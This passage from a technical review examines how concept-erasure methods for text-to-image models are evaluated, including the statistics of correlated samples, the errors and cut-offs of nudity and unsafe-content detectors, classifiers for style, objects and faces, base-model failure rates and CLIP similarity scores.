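Here *m* is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the correlation. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.41, the 4,000 images give about as much information as 455 independent ones, so the margin of error on ESD's 12.8% failure rate grows from about 1 percentage point to about 3.

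More seeds would hardly help. Five seeds per prompt would already be equivalent to about 380 independent images, and even an unlimited number of seeds could not raise this above 200 ÷ 0.41, or about 490. Using more prompts is much more effective, because 4,000 different prompts with one image each would be equivalent to 4,000 independent images.

This correction matters only if the result is meant to apply to other prompts of the same kind. If the question is how often these particular 200 prompts produce nudity, the ordinary interval is good enough, and extra seeds make it narrower. Zhu's intervals for explicit prompts apply only to the prompts tested, since all 1,500 images came from four prompts. Even if the correlation were only 0.05, those images would provide only as much evidence about explicit prompts in general as 76 independent images.

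## Detectors for nudity and other unsafe content

The errors of NudeNet and other detectors of unsafe content can change a great deal with the generator, the prompts and the chosen cut-off.

### How the main detectors work

NudeNet is an object detector, a network that draws a box around each body part it finds in an image. It labels each box with the body part, whether the part is exposed or covered, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Testers choose which exposed parts to include and ignore boxes below a confidence cut-off. Some papers count the remaining boxes. Others classify an image as nude if at least one box remains, so a single wrong box can cause a picture of a dressed person to be classified as nude.

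Q16 gives one verdict for the whole image, safe or harmful. It uses CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into vectors so that a picture lies close to texts that describe it. Q16's developers did not write a text for each verdict. They learned two vectors that take the place of prompts, using photographs that people had rated for moral content. With *v* as the image's vector, the rule is

$$\text{harmful if } \cos(v, p_{\text{harmful}}) > \cos(v, p_{\text{safe}})$$

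The Q16 detector is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. It therefore covers violence as well as nudity, and its output doesn't indicate which it found.

Open-NSFW2 also judges the whole image, but only for sexual content, which it scores from 0 to 1. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model fine-tuned to assess safety, rates an image as safe or unsafe and assigns it to one of nine categories, so testers can count only the unsafe ratings for sexual content.

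### How much nudity they miss

Liu and colleagues tested NudeNet and Q16 on three collections, each with equal numbers of nude and harmless images. The first was 7,600 photographs from NudeNet's own dataset. The second was 2,000 images from LAION, the web collection that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data. The third was 8,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts with a word for nudity, such as "a naked man standing under a waterfall", and prompts without one.

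| Detector | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | NudeNet's dataset | 99.0% | 49.9% |
| NudeNet | LAION | 98.7% | 51.1% |
| NudeNet | Generated | 99.6% | 56.9% |
| Q16 | NudeNet's dataset | 69.2% | 38.7% |
| Q16 | LAION | 87.5% | 23.3% |
| Q16 | Generated | 88.4% | 5.8% |

NudeNet almost never raised a false alarm, and its figures for generated images imply a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. But it missed 43% of the generated nudes and half of those in its own dataset, so unfamiliarity with generated images can't be the main reason it misses nudes.

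Q16 is unsuitable for measuring nudity erasure because it missed nearly all the generated nudes. Its recall was 5.8%, so a model that produced nudity in every image would get an erasure rate of 94%. Part of the problem may be that Q16 looks for offensive content, and a nude figure under a waterfall isn't necessarily offensive.

The labels for the generated images seem to have come from the prompts, so some of the apparent misses may be pictures that never showed nudity. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by reviewing images manually. They picked 300 images with easily recognisable nudity from each collection and checked NudeNet's output for six body parts in each image, or 1,800 items per collection.

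| Images | Nude images with at least one detection | Parts missed | Parts wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's dataset | 68.0% | 21.1% | 0.1% |
| LAION | 58.0% | 24.8% | 0.1% |
| Generated | 73.3% | 11.9% | 0.7% |

(The paper's text gives 68% as the lowest figure in the first column, but its table gives 58% for LAION.) Even among these easy cases, NudeNet found nothing in more than a quarter of the generated nudes. The percentages for missed parts understate how often NudeNet missed visible parts, because the 1,800 items include parts that a picture doesn't show.

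The 56.9% figure can't be used to correct every paper's results. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged 67.5% of the base model's images in their 20-seed test. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the audit's error rates gives an impossible true rate of 119%, so NudeNet must have caught a larger share of the nudity in those images than in the audit. Recall depends on how visible the nudity is, which is easier to detect in a close portrait than in a distant figure seen from behind.

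### Recall on erased models

A detector's low recall has little effect on measured relative erasure if recall is the same for the base and erased models, but Komaei Koma and colleagues' results suggest that recall differs between them. They graded six models from their 20-seed test with both NudeNet and Open-NSFW2.

| Model | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Open-NSFW2 | Relative erasure, NudeNet | Relative erasure, Open-NSFW2 |
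|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.5% | 85.2% | – | – |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 75% | 61% |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 85% | 66% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 17.3% | 91% | 80% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 92% | 85% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 92% | 86% |

On the base model's images, NudeNet flagged 79% as many as Open-NSFW2 did, but on the erased models' images it flagged only 35% to 51% as many. All five methods therefore score better when measured with NudeNet, and EAP's score improves the most, by 19 percentage points.

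The difference probably means that both detectors miss a larger share of the nudity that survives erasure, perhaps because erasure leaves it partial or distorted. Extra false alarms by Open-NSFW2 are a less likely explanation, because human annotators, who labelled images from 100 of the prompts, found even more nudity than Open-NSFW2 did, including in 24% of ESD's images.

### A retrained classifier

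In response to their audit, Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of CLIP's image network, which they kept fixed. They used about 420,000 images, 32,000 of them generated. On the generated test images, the classifier reached 99.3% precision and 99.0% recall for nudity.

This test was easy because the training and test images came from the same unmodified generator and the same kinds of prompt. On photographs from NudeNet's dataset, recall was just as high but precision was only 88.1%. With equal numbers of nude and harmless images, that means a false-positive rate of about 13%, compared with 0.7% for generated images and 6% for LAION.

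Such a change would greatly affect measurements of erasure. At the 13% rate, an erased model that never produced nudity would still appear to fail on 13% of its images. Liu and colleagues used the classifier to score ten erased models, but the 99% figures come only from the base model's images. The classifier is probably a large improvement for Stable Diffusion, since it finds most of what NudeNet misses, but its accuracy on images distorted by erasure is unclear.

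### False alarms on FLUX

NudeNet can also flag images of clothed people. *TEA*, which erases concepts by retraining the text encoder, tests its method on FLUX.1-dev with the MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D sets of adversarial prompts. After erasure, NudeNet still flagged 48.1% of the Ring-A-Bell images. The paper shows examples counted as failures in which the people are clothed and NudeNet has marked an upper chest, midriff or shoulder. LlavaGuard then rated the same images.

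| Prompts | Model | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Base | 67.9% | 11.5% |
| MMA | After TEA | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Base | 72.2% | 46.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | After TEA | 48.1% | 16.5% |
| P4D | Base | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| P4D | After TEA | 13.2% | 0.8% |

On Ring-A-Bell, relative erasure is 33% when measured with NudeNet and 65% with LlavaGuard. The paper argues that LlavaGuard is the better detector here because it doesn't classify bare skin on a clothed person as unsafe.

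LlavaGuard also makes errors, such as possibly rating mild nudity as safe, and a few example pictures can't establish how often each detector was wrong. But LlavaGuard would have to be extremely insensitive to explain the whole gap, since its recall could be at most about 17% if NudeNet were right about all of the base model's MMA images. A large share of NudeNet's detections there were probably false alarms. However, LlavaGuard rated only images from the base model and TEA, so the comparison doesn't show how rival methods would score with LlavaGuard.

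### How one detector can do both

NudeNet's near-perfect precision in the audit seems to contradict these results. Suppose LlavaGuard missed half of the nudity in the base model's MMA images, so that 23% of them showed nudity. Even if NudeNet caught all of those, it would also have had to flag about 58% of the harmless images to reach 67.9% overall, compared with about 0.2% of harmless images in the audit.

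The harmless images in the two tests were different, though. The audit's came from ordinary prompts for someone beside a lake or under a waterfall. MMA prompts come from a search for inputs that produce nudity, so even the images without nudity are likely to show low necklines and bare midriffs. A detector can easily pass the first kind of image and wrongly flag the second. The audit contained few such borderline cases, so its precision figure is weak evidence of how well a detector handles them.

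The same detector can miss a nude figure in an awkward pose and mistake a bare shoulder for a breast. How often it makes each error depends on the images, so it can have low recall on Stable Diffusion images and still raise many false alarms on FLUX images. The TEA paper suggests that FLUX's higher resolution and realistic skin make a body-part detector more likely to respond.

The confidence cut-off for counting a NudeNet detection also differs. In the TEA tests, it was 0.45 on MMA and 0.6 on the other sets.

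### Confidence cut-offs

Lowering the cut-off catches more real nudity but also produces more false alarms. In *GEM*, a paper on an erasure method for flow-matching models, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested the same unmodified FLUX.1-dev with NudeNet on prompts from the same three sources, using a cut-off of 0.6 throughout.

| Prompts | Cut-off in *TEA* | Flagged in *TEA* | Cut-off in *GEM* | Flagged in *GEM* |
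|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 0.45 | 67.9% | 0.6 | 27.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.6 | 72.2% | 0.6 | 63.9% |
| P4D | 0.6 | 58.7% | 0.6 | 47.4% |

The two papers' figures differ by 8 and 11 percentage points where the cut-offs match, and by 40 points on MMA, where the cut-offs differ. The comparison is rough, since the percentages imply that the papers used different numbers of Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompts, and other settings may differ too. Still, the difference in cut-offs is the most likely explanation for much of the MMA gap.

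The TEA paper follows the paper that introduced RECE in using a lower cut-off for MMA. This makes its results easier to compare with older work but harder to compare with *GEM*. It also means that TEA's average attack success rate combines MMA results at a cut-off of 0.45 with results on two other sets at 0.6.

The choice of cut-off can also favour one erasure method over another. If a method reduces NudeNet's confidence in a visible breast from 0.65 to 0.55, it counts as a success at a cut-off of 0.6 but a failure at 0.45. Image damage alone can also lower the confidence. When Komaei Koma and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to generated images, NudeNet's confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.68, then 0.51, then 0.25. At a cut-off of 0.6, images at the last two noise levels would count as clean even though the nudity was still there.

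The same score also means different things for different detectors. Komaei Koma and colleagues count an image as a failure when its Open-NSFW2 score exceeds 0.5. That score describes the whole image, whereas NudeNet's confidence describes one box. They also report the mean score, which needs no cut-off. It fell 79%, from 0.83 for the base model to 0.17 for ESD, while the failure count fell 85%. The mean score is not the share of images that show nudity, but it reflects changes that a single cut-off hides. Publishing each image's score would be better still, because readers could then apply the same cut-off to every paper.

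### Training against the detector that grades

Some erasure methods use a detector during training. Evaluating the result with the same detector can make the method look better than it is, because the model can lower the detector's score either by no longer producing nudity or by producing nudity that the detector misses.

At each training step in Komaei Koma and colleagues' method, the current model generates images from 20 random noise samples, and NudeNet scores each image for nudity. The method then updates the model using only the four highest-scoring samples, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Nudity that NudeNet misses gets little or no weight, so training does less to remove it. If NudeNet were also used to evaluate the erasure, it would probably miss the same images.

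The risk is smaller here than in a method that directly adjusts the model to reduce the detector's score, because NudeNet only selects and weights the samples, and no training signal passes back through it. Komaei Koma and colleagues still used different detectors in their main tests, NudeNet to guide training and Open-NSFW2 to grade the results. In an appendix they used NudeNet for both, so readers can check how much difference the separation makes. The table shows failures among 4,000 images before and after they added their method to four existing methods.

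| Existing method | Graded by NudeNet | Graded by Open-NSFW2 |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 212 → 93 (−56%) | 510 → 201 (−61%) |
| ACE | 227 → 18 (−92%) | 491 → 60 (−88%) |
| EAP | 395 → 276 (−30%) | 1,142 → 638 (−44%) |
| Receler | 251 → 102 (−59%) | 693 → 326 (−53%) |

The reduction is slightly larger under NudeNet for ACE and Receler, and smaller for ESD and EAP, so using the same detector twice did not consistently exaggerate the improvement. But it did make the remaining problem look smaller. ACE with the new method has a failure rate of 0.45% under NudeNet and 1.5% under Open-NSFW2.

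Komaei Koma and colleagues also replaced NudeNet with CLIP as the training guide and kept Open-NSFW2 as the grader. Failures rose only a little, for example from 201 to 210 for ESD and from 326 to 377 for Receler. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on a quirk of NudeNet.

A second detector is only a partial safeguard, because two detectors can miss the same images. For Receler, human annotators found a 34% reduction, well below the figure from either detector.

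### Violence, horror and hate

NudeNet has no labels for blood, weapons or hateful symbols, so tests on violence often use Q16. Grebe and colleagues tested the removal of "bloody gore" from FLUX.1-dev with two kinds of prompt. Some prompts asked for the target directly, for example "a photo of bloody gore". Others contained the word "blood" and came from the disturbing-content part of T2I-RiskyPrompts, a benchmark of unsafe requests. The table shows the share of images that Q16 classified as harmful. Concept Ablation and EraseFlow are two other fine-tuning methods.

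| Model | Simple gore prompts | T2I-RiskyPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 83.9% |
| Concept Ablation | 66% | 79.0% |
| UCE | 50% | 79.8% |
| EraseFlow | 20% | 65.5% |
| ESD | 4% | 73.7% |
| GEM | 0% | 50.8% |

Q16 flagged all the base model's images from the simple prompts, so it responds to gore much more readily than to nudity. Liu and colleagues' audit measured the 5.8% recall only on nudity, so that figure doesn't show how accurate Q16 is on gore.

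The results after erasure are harder to interpret. ESD looks almost perfect on the simple prompts, but on T2I-RiskyPrompts it reduced the share of images flagged as harmful by only 10 percentage points. ESD may fail when a prompt describes a full scene. Or the blood may have disappeared, but Q16 still flagged the image because of a corpse or a weapon that the prompt also mentioned. If the target is blood, the erased model should leave the rest of the scene in place. Q16's output doesn't show why it flagged an image, so its scores can't separate these explanations.

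Horror is even harder to reduce to a list of visible things, because a picture can be frightening without showing an injury. Hate often depends on context. The same symbol can appear in a museum display and on a recruitment poster, and a detector that only locates symbols would treat the two alike. LlavaGuard has categories for hate and violence, but the TEA comparison used only its ratings of sexual content. With a general vision-language model, like the one Chen and colleagues used, testers can at least ask about a specific concept. When a paper uses only Q16, its result is best read as a change in how many images are disturbing in general, because Q16 can't confirm that a particular concept is gone.

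## Classifiers for artistic style, objects and named people

Researchers usually test for a style, an object or a person with a classifier that scores an image against a fixed list of names. The result depends on what else is on the list and on how high the target has to rank to count as detected. The base model's failures also matter more for some targets than for others.

### The usual style classifier

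Many tests of style erasure use a classifier from *To Generate or Not?* (2023). The classifier is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them. According to *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), it started as a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its developers then fine-tuned it on WikiArt, a collection of paintings, to choose between 129 classes, including Van Gogh.

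A classifier trained to identify painters learns whatever separates one painter's works from another's. Van Gogh's paintings share thick brushstrokes, but many of them also show wheat fields, cypresses or sunflowers. Nothing in the training forces the classifier to ignore the subject. A realistic picture of sunflowers might therefore get a fairly high score for Van Gogh, even though it is what a successful erasure of his style should produce.

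### First place, top three or top ten

The classifier ranks all 129 classes for every image, so testers have to decide how high the erased artist can rank before the image counts as a failure. *To Generate or Not?* reports results for both the top class alone and the top three. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* uses the top three. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, use the top ten.

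If the classifier gives an image a score of 35% for Gauguin and 33% for Van Gogh, the first rule counts Van Gogh's style as erased, although the classifier hardly distinguishes between the two painters. The other two rules count the image as a failure. If Van Gogh instead ranks eighth with a score of 1%, the top-ten rule still counts a failure, because it depends only on rank.

If the classifier ranked artists at random, Van Gogh would come first for 0.8% of images, in the top three for 2.3% and in the top ten for 7.8%. Liu and colleagues accept a landscape in the style of another Post-Impressionist as a correct result of erasing Van Gogh, but he would be much more likely to appear in the top ten for such an image than by chance. The top-ten rule can therefore count good erasure as failure, while the top-guess rule can miss pictures that people would still recognise as imitations.

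Published results for the same method differ greatly. The table compares erasure rates from three papers. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), one of the three, used a vision-language judge instead of the 129-class classifier.

| Test | Base model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 artists, 129-class classifier, rule not stated | 32.2% | 98.3% | 95.3% |
| 10 styles, vision-language judge | 36.2% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
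| Van Gogh only, 129-class classifier, top ten | 0.0% | 90.0% | 43.5% |

The first row comes from Wei and colleagues and the last from Li and colleagues. ESD does better than UCE in all three tests, but the gap grows from 3 percentage points to more than 46. The ranking rule is one possible reason, but the artists and prompts also differ. UCE appears to remove styles almost completely in the first row, but usually to fail in the last.

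### From paintings to generated images

Liu and colleagues audited the style classifier along with NudeNet and Q16. They tested whether the style classifier could recognise Van Gogh's style in WikiArt paintings, LAION images and images generated by Stable Diffusion. It did well on WikiArt, which supplied its training data. On the other two collections, its precision stayed high but its recall was poor, although somewhat better on generated images than on LAION.

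The classifier therefore misses many generated images in Van Gogh's style but rarely detects the style in images that lack it. This makes every erasure rate too high, including the base model's. As with nudity, relative erasure will also be too high if the classifier misses a larger share of Van Gogh-style images from the erased model than from the base model.

A style classifier that works on one generator's images can be useless on another's. *D-Scope* (2026), a paper on steering newer image generators, tested the classifier released with UnlearnCanvas, a dataset of images in many different styles. The classifier's top prediction was correct for only 9.9% of images from SANA-Sprint and 9.5% of images from Nitro-1-PixArt. Measured with a classifier this inaccurate, an unmodified model would have an erasure rate of about 90%.

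The generators may be partly responsible, since some may be unable to draw some of the styles at all. *D-Scope* therefore trained a new classifier for each generator on 50 styles and kept only the styles that both classifiers recognised at least 80% of the time. Ten styles passed, including Van Gogh, Ukiyoe and Pop Art. The selection used only unmodified images and was made before anyone saw the steering results, so it could not favour styles that the method suppressed well. However, the results apply only to styles that are easy to recognise.

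Liu and colleagues also retrained their CLIP-based nudity classifier with an added part for Van Gogh's style. It reached 99.0% recall and 98.6% precision on generated images, and 93.7% recall and 92.7% precision on WikiArt paintings. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.5% on generated images and 7% on the paintings.

The negative examples probably explain much of that difference. For the generated images, the negatives came from the same prompts without the style, such as "A picture of a sunflower in a vase". This helps stop the classifier from relying on sunflowers, but it mostly tests whether the classifier can tell a Van Gogh imitation from an ordinary picture. The WikiArt negatives were works by other painters, which are harder to tell apart from a Van Gogh. If an erased model replaces Van Gogh's style with a similar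 painter's, the 7% on WikiArt may be the better estimate of how often the classifier wrongly detects Van Gogh.

### Measuring similarity of style

Instead of asking a classifier for a name, testers can measure how much an image has changed. The most common measure is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two images by their features in a neural network. Despite the name, it is a distance, so a higher value means less similar images:

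$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l \odot \left(f_l(x)_{hw}-f_l(y)_{hw}\right)\right\|^2$$

Here *f* stands for the features of layer *l* at position (*h*, *w*), scaled to unit length, and *H* and *W* are that layer's height and width. The weights *w* come from training on people's judgments of which images look more alike.

To test a style erasure, testers can generate images from the same prompts and seeds with the base and erased models, then use LPIPS to measure the distance between each pair. The distance should be large for the erased artist and small for other artists. But LPIPS compares images position by position, so moving a house from left to right increases the distance even if the style stays the same. A large distance for the erased artist can also mean that the erasure has ruined the picture.

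Liu and colleagues instead use LPIPS to test whether erasing the target preserves the rest of the image. They compare the erased model's images for a prompt that includes the target with the base model's images for the same prompt without it, averaging over many pairs. Since most of these pairs have different seeds, the distance would be large even if both sets came from the base model. Measuring the distance in that case too would show how much of the total is due to erasure.

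Style descriptors are designed to ignore layout. An older kind records how often visual features occur together anywhere in the image, which captures texture and colour but not where things are. More recent descriptors come from networks trained to give works by the same artist similar vectors. Testers can then measure how close a generated image is in style to a set of the artist's real works.

Neither kind of style measure removes the influence of the subject entirely. A night sky adds a lot of dark blue whatever the style, and a network trained on Monet's paintings can learn to associate him with water lilies because he often painted them. Testers can check for this by comparing a portrait and a vase of sunflowers, both in Van Gogh's style, with a photograph of the same kind of vase. If the two vase pictures score as more similar than the two Van Gogh imitations, the measure depends more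 on subject than on style.

### Object classifiers

For objects, the usual classifier is ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An image normally counts as containing the object only if the object is the network's top prediction, although *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* accepts any of the top three when the target is the tench, a kind of fish. Liu and colleagues measured how often ResNet-50 recognised parachutes and churches.

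| Images | Recall, parachutes | Recall, churches |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| LAION | 83.5% | 56.2% |
| Generated | 70.2% | 75.8% |

Precision was at least 99.8% in every case, so false alarms hardly matter here. Recall was low for a different reason with each object. For parachutes, it fell steadily as the images became less like the training data. For churches, it was no worse on generated images than on ImageNet's own photographs.

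The classifier probably misses churches partly because it assigns only one class to each image. ImageNet also has classes for monasteries, castles and lakesides, and the classifier could easily choose "lakeside" when the prompt asks for a church next to a river. An image can therefore clearly show a church and still count as a successful erasure.

With so few false alarms, the Rogan–Gladen correction amounts to dividing by the recall. If ResNet-50 labels 10% of generated images as parachutes, about 14% actually show one.

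The retrained classifier by Liu and colleagues had much better recall on generated images, at 99.4% for churches and about 97% for parachutes. They used it to score ten erasure methods, most of which erased parachutes well but churches poorly.

Classifiers that can report several objects in an image avoid the problem of having to choose only one. Wei and colleagues compared three such systems before choosing one for their benchmark. ML-Decoder scores each of the everyday objects in COCO separately. ShareGPT4V generates a long caption, from which they extracted the objects. With CLIP, they counted an object as present if its similarity score passed a threshold. Annotators listed the objects in 50 images for each of four erased objects and three erasure methods.

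The score for each image was the Jaccard index, which is the number of objects on both the system's list and the annotators' list, divided by the number on either list. For example, one image showed a person, a handbag and a backpack. ML-Decoder found all three but added a suitcase, so it scored 3/4.

| Images from | ML-Decoder | ShareGPT4V | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
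| MACE | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| UCE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| ESD | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

ShareGPT4V made no errors on the base model's images but performed worst of the three systems on the erased models' images, so validating only on the base model would have led a researcher to choose the least reliable one for evaluating erasure.

Erasure may not explain all of the drop. The base model received only prompts that named the object, while the erased models also received descriptions, which may have produced more complicated scenes. The Jaccard index also covers every object in the image, so it doesn't show how often each system was wrong about the erased one. Still, the best system's fall from 0.97 to 0.68 is a strong reason to check object classifiers against human labels on erased images, as Wei and colleagues did.

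### Recognising named people

A face recognition system usually detects each face in an image, then crops and straightens it. A network then turns the face into an embedding, a vector that should be similar across pictures of the same person and different from those of other people. To name the person, the system can either pick the best match from a fixed list or compare the embedding with those of reference photographs.

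Most papers on celebrity erasure use the open-source GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which recognizes 2,300 faces. Moon and colleagues cite an accuracy of 98% for it, but that figure doesn't show how well the detector handles generated faces, or the distorted ones that erasure can produce. The detector also picks the best match from its list even when the face belongs to nobody on it, so it may label an invented person as a celebrity.

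The standard test comes from *MACE* (2024), the paper that introduced the method of that name to erase many concepts at once. It starts with 200 celebrities whom the detector recognised more than 99% of the time in portraits by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some form the group to erase and others the group to keep. The detector's top guess should be wrong as often as possible for the first group and right as often as possible for the second. A harmonic mean combines the two results:

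$$H = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-A_{\text{erased}}}+\dfrac{1}{A_{\text{kept}}}}$$

Each *A* is the detector's accuracy on one group. If the detector still recognises 5% of the images of erased celebrities and 90% of those of kept ones, *H* is 0.92. A model that can no longer draw any celebrity scores zero, although its erasure is perfect. The kept celebrities are important to test because erasing one person can also affect others who share a name. *MACE* gives the example of Bill Murray, who is hard to preserve when Bill Clinton is among those erased.

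Later papers reuse the list. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) erases 50 of the 200 celebrities and keeps 100, with five prompt templates and five seeds for each person. With only 25 images per person, one image changes a person's result by 4 percentage points. The paper also has the generator avoid flaws such as "cropped", "blurry" and "long neck". This makes faces easier to recognise, but the results may not apply to the less tidy pictures from ordinary prompts.

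### Images without a face

After erasure, a prompt that names a celebrity may produce a landscape or a shapeless figure, so the detector has no face to identify. Testers can count such images as successful erasures or exclude them, and this choice can change which method looks better.

In an invented example, two methods each produce 100 images of an erased celebrity. Method A produces a face in only 60 images, and the detector recognises the celebrity in 6 of them. Method B always produces a face, and the detector recognises the celebrity in 8.

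| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure rate, faceless images counted as erased | 94% | 92% |
| Erasure rate, faceless images left out | 90% | 92% |
| Images that show someone else's face | 54% | 92% |

If the only aim is to protect the celebrity, the first row gives the right erasure rate, because an image without a face doesn't show their likeness. But someone who asks for a portrait should still get a portrait of somebody, and method A produces no face in 40% of cases. It is clearest to report separately the shares of images with the celebrity, with another face and with no face.

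*MACE* reports the share of images that contain a face alongside the detector's accuracy. It found that some rival methods produced images that no longer resembled people when the prompt named an erased celebrity. The harmonic mean doesn't reflect this, because faceless images of erased celebrities don't lower it. Evaluations should also report the base model's share of faceless images, since some prompts produce distant figures or people seen from behind even before erasure.

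### Private people and similarity thresholds

The detector can't name a private person, because they aren't among its 2,300 faces. Ordinary prompts usually can't test erasure either, because the base model can't draw a private person from their name alone. A test becomes meaningful if the model has memorised pictures of the person or if someone has fine-tuned it on photographs of them.

Testers then need the second kind of system, which compares embeddings. With *e* as the embedding, the rule is

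$$\text{same person if } \cos\big(e(\text{generated image}),\, e(\text{reference photo})\big) > \tau$$

where τ is the similarity threshold. A low threshold flags people who merely look alike, and a high one misses poor but recognisable likenesses. Using several reference photographs catches more likenesses but also gives more chances for a false match. If the threshold wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people, comparing each image with 20 photographs could raise the false-positive rate to about 2%.

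A threshold chosen for real photographs may not suit generated faces. It is better to set the threshold using the base model's images of the target person and of other people, and then have someone who knows the person check a sample of the erased model's images. The test also requires photographs of the person, and therefore their consent. As with NudeNet's cut-off, an erasure may only move a face's score just below the threshold while leaving the face recognisable.

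Face recognition systems can also have different error rates for different demographic groups. If a detector recognises one group's faces less often, erasure rates for that group will look too high. Differences in false matches matter more with embeddings, because a system that confuses many people within a group will detect likenesses that aren't there. Wei and colleagues chose 50 celebrities with gender and ethnicity in mind, which stops one group from dominating the average. But they report erasure only as an average over all 50, so readers can't compare the detector's errors or the erasure methods between groups.

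### Failures of the base model

The table shows how often the classifiers failed to find the target in the base models' images when Wei and colleagues named it in the prompt. It also includes two of the weaker erasure methods they tested, Concept Ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FMN (Forget-Me-Not) on version 2.1. The relative erasure figures are calculated from their erasure rates.

| Target | Base 1.4 | Concept Ablation | Relative erasure | Base 2.1 | FMN | Relative erasure |
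|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 5.7% | 16.5% | 11% | 7.3% | 5.8% | −2% |
| Celebrities | 10.3% | 71.0% | 68% | 9.5% | 22.0% | 14% |
| Styles | 32.2% | 86.4% | 80% | 47.5% | 76.2% | 55% |
| Brand logos | 57.3% | 72.7% | 36% | 57.2% | 75.8% | 43% |

Concept Ablation has almost the same erasure rate for celebrities and logos, but its relative erasure is nearly twice as high for celebrities. Most of its erasure rate for logos comes from cases where the base model already failed to produce a recognizable logo. Such failures affect the scores of strong methods less. For example, UCE's 95.3% erasure rate for styles becomes a relative erasure of 93%.

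The base model's 32.2% for styles is lowered both by images in which Stable Diffusion doesn't imitate the artist and by images in which it does but the classifier doesn't detect the style. The second kind could be common, since the classifier has low recall on generated images, but only human labels could separate the two. The figure is also an average over 40 artists, from Van Gogh to Thomas Gainsborough, and the base model probably imitates some much better than others.

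How often the detector misses a celebrity depends heavily on the prompts and on who is included. The rate was below 1% for the portraits in *MACE*, which selected people for being recognisable. Wei and colleagues also removed celebrities that the base model couldn't draw reliably, but still measured 10.3%. Moon and colleagues used about 10,000 prompts per person, written by a language model to resemble detailed user requests, and the detector missed the celebrity in 37.2% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Small or partly hidden faces in more complicated scenes may explain part of the increase.

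Base rates also matter for celebrities that the model should keep. In the retention test by Wei and colleagues, the detector recognised randomly chosen celebrities in 78.7% of the base model's images, although it had recognised 89.7% when the same 50 people were the targets. They don't explain the difference. MACE scored 89.9% for retained celebrities, so it either did no damage, if the right baseline is 89.7%, or made other celebrities easier to recognise, if the right baseline is 78.7%. The first explanation is much more plausible.

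Some researchers try to avoid the problem by screening prompts. Li and colleagues generated five images per prompt with unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept a prompt only if the detector found the target in all five. In the main test, the same model still had an erasure rate of 23.5% for parachutes and 32.0% for tench, but only 1.5% for churches.

A prompt can pass a screen of five images even if it doesn't always work. If the detector finds the target in 80% of a prompt's images, the prompt has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of passing. Screening removes the worst prompts, but the base model must still be scored on the final test.

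A screen of prompts is also valid only for the model it was run on. On Stable Diffusion 3, the same prompts gave base erasure rates of 32.5% for Van Gogh, 33.5% for churches and 47.5% for tench. UCE's erasure rate for Van Gogh was similar on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (43.5%) and Stable Diffusion 3 (38.5%). But because the base rate was zero on version 1.4 and 32.5% on version 3, relative erasure was 44% on version 1.4 and only 9% on version 3.

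## What CLIP similarity scores can and cannot show

The style, object and face classifiers can only recognise the categories they were trained on, but CLIP can compare an image with any phrase. Testers can therefore use it for Grumpy Cat or a film character without training a detector. Many erasure papers use it to check both that the target is gone and that the model can still generate other concepts.

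### One space for images and texts

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both on 400 million captioned images from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and adjusted the encoders to move each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of the other captions. After training, the vector for a photograph of a church should be closer to the vector for "a church" than to the one for "a parachute".

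The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between an image vector *v* and a text vector *c*:

$$\cos(v,c)=\frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) found no negative values, and most were between about 0 and 0.4. It therefore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1. Other papers report the plain cosine or multiply it by 100, so the same image could score 0.31, 0.78 or 31. Different versions of CLIP also give different values.

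Hessel and colleagues proposed the score for grading captions of photographs, and it matched human ratings better than older measures that compare a caption with human-written ones. They also tested it on pairs of captions, one correct and one with a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for erasure tests on objects, which also depend on whether one named thing is in the picture.

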